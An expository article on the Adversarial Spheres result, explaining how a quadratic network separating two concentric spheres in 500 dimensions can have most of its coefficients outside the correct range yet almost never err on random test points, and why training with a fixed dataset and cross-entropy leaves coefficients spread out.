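# Neural networks that add up incorrect terms and still give correct answers

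## The claim and the two-spheres task behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train it, a program runs the network on small batches of examples with known answers and, after each batch, shifts every number slightly in the direction that brings the outputs closer to those answers. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network applies, so people mostly judge the network by its results on new examples.

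*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network trained to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere in a 500-dimensional space. The network multiplies each of 500 squared quantities by a learned weight and adds up the products. About four in five of the weights lay outside the range that a perfect classifier needs, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, and its estimated error rate was about one in 100 billion. The paper argues that on a typical input the network sums "incorrect" numbers and still gets the correct answer. A model can therefore do very well on inputs that were not in its training data while "misunderstanding" its task.

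The quotation marks around "incorrect" and "misunderstanding" are in the paper itself, though an earlier version prints the word incorrect without them. "Incorrect" has an exact meaning here, because anyone can calculate which weights guarantee some errors. "Misunderstanding" is a word normally used of people, and whether it fits a sum of 500 terms is open to argument. Gilmer and six colleagues at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, presented the work in the workshop track of the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They revised it that September under a new title, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, with the claim in an appendix. As that title suggests, their main subject was adversarial examples, inputs that someone deliberately alters or searches for so that a model gets them wrong, and the remark about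 incorrect numbers was a by-product.

### What a test score measures

Good results on training data, the examples a network learns from, prove little, because a large network can fit those examples closely and still do badly on others. This is called overfitting. To check for it, researchers usually hold back some examples and test the network on those. MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, includes a held-back set, and current methods identify the right digit in about 99.87% of those images.

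Test error is the share of fresh inputs, drawn at random from the same source as the training data, that a model gets wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate two quantities that this phrase can cover. The empirical error is the average over the examples that someone actually tested:

R̂(f) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, N the number of test examples, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its true label. For a plain count of mistakes, ℓ is 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected error is the value this average would approach as the number of test examples grew without limit. The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test examples played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

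People usually want to conclude more than this, but according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, any step from a score to a broader claim about the task needs assumptions that the score does not supply. When a model gets millions of new cases right, memory cannot be the explanation, so people naturally infer that training has found the rule behind the answers, as they would for a pupil who solves every new long division correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Reading an ImageNet score as progress on image classification in general requires assuming that the collection represents that task properly and that the result would hold up on other versions of it.

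The two-spheres case is odd because those worries do not arise. The test points come from exactly the distribution that defines the task, so there is no wider task for them to misrepresent. The points are also spread uniformly over each sphere, so the data has no quirks for a model to exploit. Critics of benchmarks say that exploiting such quirks inflates models' test scores, according to Hardt's summary of their case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Here a more basic assumption fails, namely that only the right rule, or something very close to it, could score so well.

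When a network chooses between two classes, its last step produces a single number, the logit. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, a logit of 3 becomes about 95%, and a logit of −3 becomes about 5%. In the spheres task, a positive logit means "outer sphere" and a negative one means "inner sphere". The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the model's answer changes, which here is the set of points where the logit is 0. Test error depends only on which side of this surface the test points fall, so it stays the same if the surface bulges in a region where random points almost never land.

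### The concentric spheres task

An input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. In most of the experiments n is 500. The length of the input is its distance from the origin, and by Pythagoras the squared length is the sum of the squared coordinates:

‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

The concentric spheres task is to decide whether a point lies on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 or on that of a sphere of radius R = 1.3 with the same centre. The point is equally likely to come from either sphere, and all positions on a given surface are equally likely.

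The correct rule is to add up the n squares and compare the total with a threshold. The total is 1 for every point on the inner sphere and 1.69 for every point on the outer sphere, so any threshold between those values classifies every point correctly. The boundary farthest from both classes is the sphere halfway between them, with radius 1.15, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1.32. Every square must count equally in the total because the spheres are the same in every direction.

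Gilmer and colleagues used the two-spheres task, which a pocket calculator can solve, to study a puzzle about image recognition because nearly everything that is obscure about photographs is explicit here. A one-line formula separates the spheres, whereas no formula separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, so no one can look at a weight inside an image classifier and say it is wrong. The researchers can also generate as many points as they like. They trained some networks on a continuous stream of new points and others on a fixed set, which separates the effects of limited data from everything else. A perfect classifier exists, and some of the networks they trained can provably represent it, so the choice of network doesn't explain the errors those networks make. The researchers could also make the task harder or easier by changing n or R.

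*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses the same dataset for a similar reason. The paper presents a method with a mathematical guarantee, and because the spheres are perfectly separable and their geometry is well understood, it can compare that guarantee with the best possible result.

Gilmer and colleagues call the choice of 1.3 a bit arbitrary, and they did not explore in detail how the gap between the spheres affects their results. They also say that such a simple problem is unlikely to capture all the complexities of natural images. The task can show that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it works, but finding out how common the failure is elsewhere requires other evidence.

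### How a random point spreads its length

Everything odd about the task arises because the squared length of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere divides almost evenly between any two large, equal-sized groups of axes.

This follows from how one generates such a point. One draws n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), then divides each by the length of the vector they form. If n = 500, the squares of the first 250 numbers, before the division, sum to 250 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, or 9%. The spread is this small because the large and small squares mostly offset each other. The same is true of the other 250, so the two sums are nearly equal, and dividing by the length doesn't change their ratio.

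Cook (2019), in *random projection*, gives the exact distribution. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, the share of squared length that falls on m chosen axes follows a beta distribution with parameters m/2 and (n − m)/2. For half of the axes the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation works out as

1 / √(2(n + 2))

With 500 axes, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so roughly 95% of random points have between 44% and 56% of their squared length on the first 250 axes. With 20,000 axes, the case Cook discusses, it is 0.005. Intuition from circles and globes is of little help here. On a circle, where n = 2 and "half of the axes" means one axis, the standard deviation is 0.35, and shares near 0 or 1 are more common than shares near one half.

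"Almost evenly" is true of groups of axes but not of single axes. One axis out of 500 has an average share of 0.002 with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so individual axes differ widely. *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector* (Samani, 2025) proves that the coordinates of a random point on the sphere, rescaled by √n and sorted by size, have a distribution very close to the bell curve, and that the chance of a noticeable departure shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Nearly every random point therefore has the same mixture of large and small coordinates, and the points differ in which axes have the large ones.

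The share of the squared length that 250 axes hold therefore depends on whether they are picked before or after seeing the point. Any 250 axes fixed in advance hold about half, while the axes of the point's 250 largest coordinates hold about 93%. A trained network has in effect picked in advance, since its weights are already set when a random test point arrives. Someone looking for errors can instead choose the point to suit the weights.

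The squared length of a point on the outer sphere is 69% greater than that of a point on the inner sphere. The part of a point's squared length that falls on a fixed half of the axes typically differs from its average by about 6%. Because this spread is much smaller than the gap between the classes, a classifier can measure squared length quite inaccurately and still tell the spheres apart.

### Cancelling terms and ignored input

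A rule can measure squared length incorrectly in two ways and still give correct answers. Both are easy to see in made-up rules. Here, s is the share of a point's squared length that lies on the first 250 of 500 axes.

Suppose a rule counts each of the first 250 squares one and a half times and each of the others only half, so that all 500 terms have the wrong weight. For a point on the inner sphere, the total is 1.5s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + s, where s is the share of the squared length on the first 250 axes. Since s is nearly always close to 0.5, the overcounting and undercounting nearly cancel, and the total is nearly always close to the correct value of 1. On the outer sphere, the total is nearly always close to 1.69, which is also correct. With a threshold of 1.25, the rule errs on the inner sphere only when s exceeds 0.75, about eight standard deviations above its mean, and an error on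 the outer sphere requires a similarly unlikely point. No feasible amount of random testing would find such a point, but one is easy to construct. If the whole length of an inner-sphere point lies on the first 250 axes, the total is 1.5, and the rule misclassifies it.

A different rule adds up only the first 250 squares. Its total is about 0.5 on the inner sphere and about 0.85 on the outer one, so a threshold of 0.63 separates nearly all points. This rule does worse, with around two errors per 100,000 points, though that would still be an excellent score on most real tasks, and the error rate falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The rule works despite ignoring half of the relevant input because, for random points, the half it uses is a good guide to the rest.

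The two rules respond differently to some changes in the input. An inner-sphere point whose squared length is split equally between its first and last 250 coordinates can be moved to the outer sphere by stretching only the last 250. The rule that ignores those coordinates still gives a total of 0.5 and still answers "inner". Researchers call it excessive invariance when a model's answer stays the same despite an input change that should alter it. The rule with the cancelling weights registers half of the increase in squared length, so its total rises from 1 to about 1.35, which is enough for the right answer.

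The two cases overlap arithmetically, because ignoring an axis is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and the low threshold in effect overcounts the remaining axes. Both occur in the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained, and their paper treats them as examples of the same freedom to get details wrong. However, a large enough change along an axis can still alter the answer if the axis's weight is merely too small, but not if the weight is zero.

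## How wrong coefficients add up to right answers

The made-up cancelling rule has the same form as the quadratic network, which Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres task. They chose this network because, unlike most networks, it has a decision boundary that one can write down exactly. Some algebra reduces its half a million learned numbers to 500 coefficients. These coefficients alone determine how often the network errs, and a simple inequality identifies the ones that guarantee at least one error.

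### From half a million weights to 500 coefficients

A quadratic network has one hidden layer, a set of intermediate values between the input and the output. In the 500-dimensional experiments, this layer had 1,000 units. Each unit multiplies the 500 input coordinates by its own 500 learned weights, adds up the products and squares the total. The network then adds up the 1,000 squares, multiplies the sum by a learned number w and adds a learned constant b. In total, it has 500 × 1,000 + 2 = 500,002 learned numbers.

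The hidden weights form a matrix W₁ with 1,000 rows and 500 columns, and the product W₁x is the list of hidden values before squaring. The logit is therefore

logit = w · Σ (W₁x)² + b

where the sum runs over the hidden units.

A toy version with two coordinates and two hidden units shows what happens next. Suppose that the first unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the second computes half of x₁ − x₂. Their squares add up to

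(x₁ + x₂)² + ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = 1.25x₁² + 1.25x₂² + 1.5x₁x₂

The last term mixes the two coordinates, so this formula does not directly show how much weight the network gives each direction. Measuring along the diagonals instead, with z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, removes the mixed term and makes the same sum 2z₁² + 0.5z₂². If w = 1 and b = −2, the logit is 0 wherever z₁² + 0.25z₂² = 1, which gives one diagonal full weight and the other a quarter.

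Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, finds such axes for any matrix. It splits W₁ into three factors, W₁ = U D Vᵀ, which act on the input one after another. Vᵀ rotates the input (possibly with a reflection), D multiplies each rotated coordinate by a number dᵢ that is zero or positive, and U turns the result into a list of 1,000 hidden values without changing its length. The sum of the squared hidden values is a squared length, so U drops out:

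Σ (W₁x)² = ‖U D z‖² = ‖D z‖² = Σ dᵢ²zᵢ², with z = Vᵀx

The decision boundary is where the logit equals 0. Setting w · Σ dᵢ²zᵢ² + b to 0 and dividing by −b gives

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1, with αᵢ = w · dᵢ² / (−b)

Here αᵢ is the network's coefficient for the squared input along its i-th axis. In a network that has learned the task, w is positive and b is negative, so longer inputs get higher logits and no coefficient is below zero. The network outputs "outer" when the sum exceeds 1 and "inner" when it is below 1.

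This boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, which is a sphere stretched or squashed by a different factor along each axis. Its half-length along axis i is 1/√αᵢ. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, start from the same formula and count the numbers needed to describe such a boundary, which are n lengths for the axes and on the order of n² numbers for their orientation. For n = 500, the exact count is 500 lengths and 124,750 numbers for the orientation, so most of the freedom in the 500,002 learned numbers does not affect any answer.

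The orientation of a network's axes affects where its errors are, but not its error rate. The spheres look the same from every direction, so a rotation doesn't change the distribution of random points on them. Two networks with the same 500 coefficients therefore have the same error rate, even if their axes point in different directions.

### Why the permitted range runs from 0.592 to 1

Rotation does not change lengths, so for a point on the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1. The sum Σαᵢzᵢ² is then an average of the coefficients αᵢ, weighted by zᵢ². On the outer sphere the squares add up to R² = 1.69, so the sum is 1.69 times such an average.

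The network therefore classifies a point on the inner sphere correctly when the point's weighted average is below 1, and a point on the outer sphere correctly when it is above 1/R² = 1/1.69 ≈ 0.592.

A weighted average of the coefficients always lies between the smallest and the largest. If all 500 coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1, so does every average, and the network classifies every point on both spheres correctly. If one coefficient lies outside that range, the average for any point on that coefficient's axis equals the coefficient, and the network misclassifies such points on one of the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the network is perfect if and only if every coefficient lies in the range from 1/R² to 1.

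A coefficient that is too high causes errors on the inner sphere, and one that is too low causes errors on the outer sphere. A coefficient of 1.2 gives the inner-sphere point on its axis a total of 1.2, so the network classifies that point as "outer". It causes no errors on the outer sphere, where it only pushes the total further above 1. With a coefficient of 0.4, the outer-sphere point on its axis gets a total of 1.69 × 0.4, or about 0.68, so the network classifies it as "inner", while points on the inner sphere move further from being misclassified.

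The ends of the range, coefficients of 1 and 0.592, correspond to half-lengths of 1 and 1.3, so geometrically a network is perfect when its ellipsoid fits between the two spheres. A coefficient of 1.2 gives a half-length of 0.91, which puts part of the ellipsoid inside the inner sphere, and a coefficient of 0.4 gives 1.58, which puts part of it outside the outer sphere.

In two dimensions, a wrong coefficient is easy to notice by testing a handful of random points. The toy network above has coefficients of 1 and 0.25, so its ellipse reaches a distance of 2 along one diagonal, and the network misclassifies about 47% of the outer circle.

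### Estimating how often the network errs

In 500 dimensions, little of a random point's length lies along any one axis. The chance that any of the 500 axes accounts for at least a tenth of the point's squared length is about 2 in 10 billion. Because the point's weights are spread over hundreds of axes, its weighted average of the coefficients stays close to their plain average. As long as that plain average is well inside the permitted range, individual coefficients can be far outside it.

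Gilmer and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the error rate. They write a random point on the inner sphere as zᵢ = uᵢ/‖u‖, where the uᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. The network errs when Σαᵢzᵢ² > 1. Multiplying both sides by ‖u‖², which is Σuᵢ², and moving everything to the left gives

X = Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0

This step gets rid of an awkward dependence. The coordinates of a point on a sphere constrain one another, because their squares must add up to a fixed total, whereas X is a sum of independent terms. The square of a standard normal number has mean 1 and variance 2, so the mean and variance of X are

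μ = Σ (αᵢ − 1)

σ² = 2 Σ (αᵢ − 1)²

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms approximately follows a bell curve, provided that no few terms dominate it. If one treats X as exactly bell-shaped, the chance that it exceeds 0 is

inner-sphere error rate ≈ 1 − Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The mean μ is negative whenever the average coefficient is below 1, so −μ/σ is the number of standard deviations by which X would have to exceed its mean for an error to occur. For the outer sphere one replaces each αᵢ − 1 by αᵢ − 0.592 and asks how often the sum falls below 0 instead of rising above it.

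The correct version of this estimate to use is in the paper's appendix. The main text prints it as 1 − Φ(μ/σ), which leaves out a minus sign, and defines σ with the formula for the variance.

The estimate becomes easier to interpret when one writes it in terms of the average coefficient and the spread around it. Let g be the distance from the average coefficient to the end of the permitted range that matters (1 for the inner sphere, 0.592 for the outer), and let v be the variance of the 500 coefficients. The number of standard deviations is then

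√(n/2) · g / √(g² + v)

No individual coefficient appears in this expression. Errors are fewer standard deviations from the average when the spread v is larger, but more when the dimension n is larger, because of the factor √(n/2). The tail of a bell curve shrinks extremely fast with each standard deviation, which is why Gilmer and colleagues write that the freedom to choose coefficients without losing accuracy increases dramatically with the input dimension. They recommend no particular values. It is enough for the coefficients to have an average near the middle of the range, (1 + 1/R²)/2 or about 0.796, and a variance that is not too high.

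### A network in which every coefficient is wrong

An invented network shows the extent of this freedom. It is the earlier cancelling rule in new units. Dividing that rule's weights of 1.5 and 0.5 by its threshold of 1.25 gives 250 coefficients of 1.2 and 250 of 0.4, all of them incorrect. No other threshold would bring them all into range, because the larger value is three times the smaller, while the top of the range is only 1.69 times the bottom.

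The average coefficient is 0.8. For a typical point on the inner sphere, the heavily weighted half of the axes contributes 0.6 and the other half contributes 0.2. The total is 0.8, the same as in a perfect network, where every coefficient is 0.8 and each half contributes 0.4. On the outer sphere, the typical total is 1.35, which is also on the correct side of the threshold of 1.

The network errs on an inner-sphere point only if s, the share of squared length on the heavily weighted axes, exceeds 0.75, and on an outer-sphere point only if s is below 0.24.

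The share s follows the beta distribution that Cook gives, here Beta(125, 125). *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) proves that the same distribution holds for any fixed subspace, not only for the original coordinate axes. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (Li, 2026) derives it for a fixed point and a random subspace.

This distribution gives an error rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ on the inner sphere and 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the outer. Test points come from both spheres equally often, so a computer checking a billion random points per second would take about five years on average to find one error.

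The answers are right almost entirely because the dimension is high. The error rates below are for smaller versions of the task, with the same two values, each on half of the axes.

| Dimensions | Inner sphere, exact | Outer sphere, exact | Inner sphere, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 500 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

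A classifier with these coefficients is bad in four dimensions and still mediocre in 20. The coefficients are equally wrong in every row.

### How far to trust the normal approximation

For the 500-dimensional network, μ = 250 × (−0.6) + 250 × 0.2 = −100 and σ² = 2 × (250 × 0.36 + 250 × 0.04) = 200, so σ is about 14.1 and an error lies 7.07 standard deviations out. The bell curve puts the chance of that at about 8 × 10⁻¹³, roughly 65,000 times the exact rate. (The misprinted formula would give an error rate of 69%.)

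The bell-curve approximation overestimates the chance that X rises above 0 here. Most of the variation in X comes from the 250 axes with coefficients of 0.4. For X to rise above 0, the squares on those axes must add up to far less than usual, and such low totals are rarer for a sum of squares than they would be under a bell curve.

For other sets of coefficients, the formula's estimate is too low, so it is not a safe upper limit on the error rate. Suppose that 499 coefficients are 0.75, safely in range, and one is 10. The formula gives an inner-sphere error rate of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the network misclassifies a point whenever the axis with coefficient 10 accounts for more than 2.7% of the point's squared length, which happens for about 2 points in 10,000. The central limit theorem does not apply here because a single term supplies most of the variance of X. No trained network in the paper has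 coefficients like these, and ordinary testing would catch one that did.

Gilmer and colleagues say it is unclear how accurate the estimate is so far out in the tail. It agreed closely with the measured error rate wherever errors were frequent enough to count. They also looked for a guaranteed upper bound, but found only bounds too weak to be of interest. The agreement at measurable rates gives some reassurance about the overall shape of X, though in the table above the approximation is off by a factor of ten at 100 dimensions and by much more at 500.

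Better calculations are possible with the full list of coefficients. X has a generalised chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a weighted sum of squared normal numbers. *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution* (Das, 2024) reports that the established exact methods work well near the centre of such a distribution but are limited in accuracy or speed far out in the tails. Das describes software that can run one of these methods, which accepts both positive and negative weights, at higher precision, but this takes more computing time. A bell-curve estimate like 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻²⁰ is best read as "far too rare to find by sampling" rather than as a reliable exponent.

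### How close a typical point is to an error

Errors that would take years of sampling to find are still fairly close to ordinary points. *Some Geometric Applications of the Beta Distribution* (Frankl and Maehara, 1990) works with the angle between a line and a subspace, and the squared cosine of that angle is the share s. In the invented network, a typical inner-sphere point has s = 0.5, which puts it at 45° to the subspace of heavily weighted axes. Errors begin at s = 0.75, an angle of 30°, so turning the point 15° towards the subspace is enough to reach one.

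On a sphere of radius 1, that is a straight-line move of 0.26, whereas two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. Every heavily weighted coordinate grows by 22% and every other coordinate shrinks by 29%. The point stays on the inner sphere, so the correct answer does not change. From a typical point on the outer sphere, the nearest error is about 16° away, or a distance of 0.35.

A random move of the same size would almost never reach an error, because it would leave the share close to one half. All 500 coordinates have to change in a coordinated way, and the coefficients give the direction of each change. Errors this close are not unusual, because a general theorem limits how far away errors of a given frequency can be on any high-dimensional sphere.

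### The coefficients of the trained network

Gilmer and colleagues did not choose their network's coefficients, which it learned from a fixed set of one million points. Such training can lead to values outside the range because of what the training procedure rewards. The network made no mistakes on the 20 million test points, but its coefficients guarantee that it gets some other points wrong.

The paper gives two sets of figures for the incorrect coefficients and the error rate, and they cannot both describe the same network. In the revised version of September 2018, the main text gives 325 of 500 coefficients outside the permitted range and an estimated error rate near 10⁻²⁰, while the caption to the histogram of the coefficients gives 394 of 500 and 10⁻¹¹.

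In an earlier version of the paper, the histogram is captioned as that of a network trained on 100,000 points, but the main text gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹ for the network trained on a million. In their account of the experiment, Głuch and Urbanke pair the million training points with the rate of 10⁻²⁰. The simplest explanation is that the figures in the revised text belong to the million-point network and those in the caption to a network trained on a tenth of the data, but this is a guess. Either way, most of the coefficients were incorrect, 65% by the first count and 79% by the second.

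The formula for the estimate gives a rough check on whether such counts are plausible alongside such low error rates. If the average coefficient is in the middle of the permitted range, at 0.796, the number of standard deviations is the same for both spheres. An estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹ corresponds to 6.7 standard deviations, which requires the coefficients themselves to have a standard deviation of about 0.44. An error rate of 10⁻²⁰ corresponds to 9.3 standard deviations and requires the coefficients to have a standard deviation of about 0.28. The permitted range extends only 0.204 to either side of its middle, so with either spread we would expect a large share of the coefficients to fall outside it. Such counts are therefore at least possible at both error rates.

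### What "incorrect" means here

A coefficient can be proved incorrect for inputs that have all or much of their length on a single axis, but this tells us almost nothing about how the network handles random inputs. For example, a network with 499 coefficients at 0.796 and one at 1.2 fails on an inner-sphere point only if more than half of the point's squared length lies on the axis with the 1.2 coefficient. A random point has on average a five-hundredth of its squared length there, and the chance that it has more than half is below 10⁻⁷⁷. No random test that anyone could run would distinguish this imperfect network from a perfect one.

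The number of incorrect coefficients is therefore a poor guide to the error rate, and lowering it can even make the network much less accurate. Multiplying all the coefficients of the invented network by two thirds, which amounts to raising its threshold, turns the values of 1.2 into 0.8 and those of 0.4 into 0.27. Half of the coefficients are now in the permitted range, where none were before. But the average has dropped to 0.53, which is below the range, and the network misclassifies more than 99.9% of the outer sphere.

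Whether a coefficient counts as correct also depends as much on the task as on the network. If the outer sphere had a radius of 2 instead of 1.3, the permitted range would run from 0.25 to 1, and a coefficient of 0.4 would be correct without any change to the network. As the spheres' radii get closer, the range narrows towards the single value 1.

A network can have every coefficient in range without following the right rule. The rule that measures squared length counts every axis equally, so its coefficients are all equal. A network whose coefficients are scattered between 0.6 and 0.99 counts some axes much more heavily than others, but all of them still meet Gilmer and colleagues' definition because the gap between the spheres is wide enough to allow for the differences. The definition permits a distorted measure of length as long as the distortion never changes an answer, even at a point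 that lies entirely on one axis.

For a typical input, the "incorrect numbers" that the network adds up are the products αᵢzᵢ². No single product is right or wrong for that input, because only their total determines the answer. A coefficient is incorrect because of the answer the network would give to a different input, where the squared length on that axis is no longer a small part of the total.

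## Why training leaves coefficients wrong or at zero

The quadratic network can end up with wrong coefficients when its supply of training data is limited. Gilmer and colleagues trained the 1,000-unit network in 500 dimensions in two ways. When they generated new random points for every batch, all 500 coefficients ended inside the permitted range, so the network was perfect. When they used a fixed set of one million points, most of the coefficients ended outside the range.

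### What a million points can settle

The run on new points took a million steps with 50 points each, so the network saw 50 million points, each once. If the other run had as many steps, it went through its million points about 50 times. Gilmer and colleagues report that a large enough quadratic network becomes perfect with enough data. They give no results for amounts between one million and 50 million, so it is unclear where the change occurs.

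The network has to learn the orientation of its axes as well as the 500 coefficients. Together these come to 125,250 free numbers, which are the independent entries of the symmetric matrix S = W₁ᵀW₁ in the network's sum xᵀSx. The training set of a million points therefore holds only about eight points for each free number.

Eight would be more than enough if training forced the network to output an exact value at every point. On the two spheres, the quantity (‖x‖² − 1)/0.69 is exactly 0 for inner points and 1 for outer points. Requiring the network to output this quantity gives one linear equation per training point. The unknowns are 125,250 matrix entries and one constant, so with 125,251 random points the only solution is the rule that counts every axis equally. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, find the same threshold in a related setting, where a quadratic network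 learns from the exact numerical outputs of another quadratic network. If the other network uses all d input directions, about d²/2 examples (125,000 for d = 500) are enough to recover it exactly.

Classification constrains the coefficients less, because an answer is right whenever the logit is on the correct side of zero. Each training point therefore gives an inequality instead of an equation, and infinitely many matrices satisfy a million inequalities. The invented network with 250 coefficients of 1.2 and 250 of 0.4 would almost certainly satisfy them all, since the chance that it errs on even one of a million random points is less than one in 100 billion. So although the training set contains enough information to determine the correct rule, a network can classify every point in it correctly without using most of that information.

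### A run that began with a perfect network

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the network trained on a fixed set had simply never reached the perfect solution. They started a run at that solution by setting the initial weights so that every coefficient was in the permitted range, then trained as before.

They used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. A loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are, and training reduces it. For a single example, cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. The loss is 0.01 if p is 99%, 0.69 if p is 50% and 6.9 if p is 0.1%. As p approaches 100%, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

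At the start of this run, the network gave points on the inner sphere a 0.0016 probability of being on the outer sphere, and points on the outer sphere a probability of 0.9994. Both answers were correct and confident, but the average loss was still above zero, at about 0.0011, so training continued to change the weights.

The average loss on test points, the usual measure of improvement, kept falling, while the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss anywhere on the spheres, rose rapidly. The number of incorrect coefficients rose at a similar rate. The network had started with no errors, but after 1,000 steps the researchers could again find points that it misclassified.

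Repeated use of the same data can't explain those first errors. With batches of 50, a thousand steps use only 50,000 points, a twentieth of the training set, so the network had probably not yet seen any point twice. The optimiser may have contributed. Gilmer and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so even very small gradients can produce sizeable steps. They do not test this. Their own explanation is that average cross-entropy does not directly track accuracy.

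### Why confidence counts for more than rare errors

The logit of the quadratic network can be written so as to separate its confidence from its decision boundary:

logit = β · (Σαᵢzᵢ² − 1), with β = −b

The coefficients αᵢ alone determine which answer the network gives. The number β multiplies every logit, so increasing it makes the network more confident in every answer, right or wrong, without changing any of them. If the perfect starting network had equal coefficients, its two starting probabilities imply that each coefficient was about 0.76 and β was about 26.5.

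Raising β by 10% would cut that network's average loss roughly in half, from 0.0011 to 0.0006, but it would not improve the decision boundary. If the network misclassified a point, the same change would push that point's logit 10% further in the wrong direction and raise its loss by nearly 10%. This is one way average loss can fall while worst-case loss rises.

Rare errors also have almost no effect on the average loss. A misclassified point with a logit of 10 on the wrong side has a loss of about 10. If one point in 100 billion is like this, these errors add 10⁻¹⁰ to the average loss. Typical points contribute about ten million times as much, even though the network classifies them correctly with more than 99.8% confidence.

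Uneven coefficients increase the loss of typical points only a little, so training does little to keep the coefficients in range. Suppose the starting network's coefficients have an average of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.28, which is roughly the spread that an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ implies. The weighted average for a random inner-sphere point then varies with a standard deviation of only 0.018, because 500 axes contribute to it. The average loss rises from about 0.0011 to 0.0013, and raising β by 3% brings it back down. Yet an inner-sphere point that lies on an axis with a coefficient of 1.3 has a logit of about 8, so the network classifies it as an outer-sphere point with more than 99.9% confidence.

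The average loss over all possible points slightly favours the correct rule. Rotating a network's axes leaves this average unchanged, because the spheres look the same from every direction. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit, so the loss at an average of several logits is never greater than the average of their losses. Averaging the matrices of all rotated versions of a network therefore cannot raise the loss, and it produces a matrix that counts every axis equally. On an endless stream of new points, this small advantage can accumulate over many steps. On a fixed set, it competes with any adjustments that lower the loss on those particular points, and 125,250 free parameters allow many of them.

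### Errors that spread out around an accurate average

Wrong coefficients give right answers only if their average is close to the middle of the permitted range. A formula for squared loss, the average squared difference between a network's output and the target value, shows why training controls the average much more tightly than the individual values. Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks*, derives an identity for inputs whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. If the network has the right axes but its i-th coefficient is off by eᵢ, the identity implies that the loss is

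2 Σ eᵢ² + (Σ eᵢ)²

If 500 coefficients are all too high by 0.1, the first term of the loss is 10 and the second is 2,500. If half are too high by 0.1 and half are too low by 0.1, the first term is still 10, but the second is zero. Each coefficient is off by the same amount in both cases, but the loss is 251 times greater when the errors all have the same sign. The ratio is the same for random points on a sphere, because a normally distributed point is a random direction multiplied by an independent length.

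Two papers from 2025 describe the full set of coefficients that such training produces. One is the paper by Erba and colleagues, and the other is *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* by Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025). In both, a quadratic network learns from the outputs of a target function of the same quadratic form, and those outputs may contain random noise. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The coefficients that minimise the loss are the same as those one would get by the following steps:

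1. Add a symmetric matrix of random numbers to the matrix of the target function.
2. Find the coefficients of the resulting matrix and subtract a constant from each, which grows with the strength of the weight decay.
3. Replace any negative coefficients with zero.

The learned coefficients are a noisy version of the true ones, with the smallest set to zero. The random matrix represents the combined effect of noisy labels and a limited number of examples.

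In the spheres task, the true coefficients are all equal. Adding the random matrix would spread them into a histogram shaped like a semicircle, reaching two standard deviations to either side of the true value. The average would hardly move. In 500 dimensions, its typical shift is about 350 times smaller than the standard deviation of the individual coefficients.

This picture roughly fits the trained networks. Semicircular distributions centred on the middle of the permitted range, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.44, would put 55% and 71% of the coefficients outside that range, respectively. The corresponding figures in the spheres paper are somewhat higher, at 65% and 79%.

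Defilippis and colleagues also find that once the number of examples N is well above d², the noise in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to √(d²/N). If that rule held for the spheres, going from one million to 50 million points would reduce a standard deviation of 0.28 to 0.04. The coefficients would then lie within about 0.08 of their average, while the permitted range extends 0.2 on either side of its midpoint. This is consistent with the perfect result on fresh data.

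The agreement is suggestive, but these theories assume squared loss and normally distributed inputs, whereas the spheres experiments used cross-entropy and inputs of two fixed lengths. The labels in the spheres task also contain no random noise, and Erba and colleagues predict that without noise the coefficients would be exactly right well before a million examples. Their theory therefore shows what happens to coefficients when something disturbs training, but the disturbance in the spheres task must come from the loss and the optimisation. Defilippis and colleagues caution that their results extend equations beyond the conditions for which anyone has proved them, although their simulations with up to 800 dimensions matched the predictions closely.

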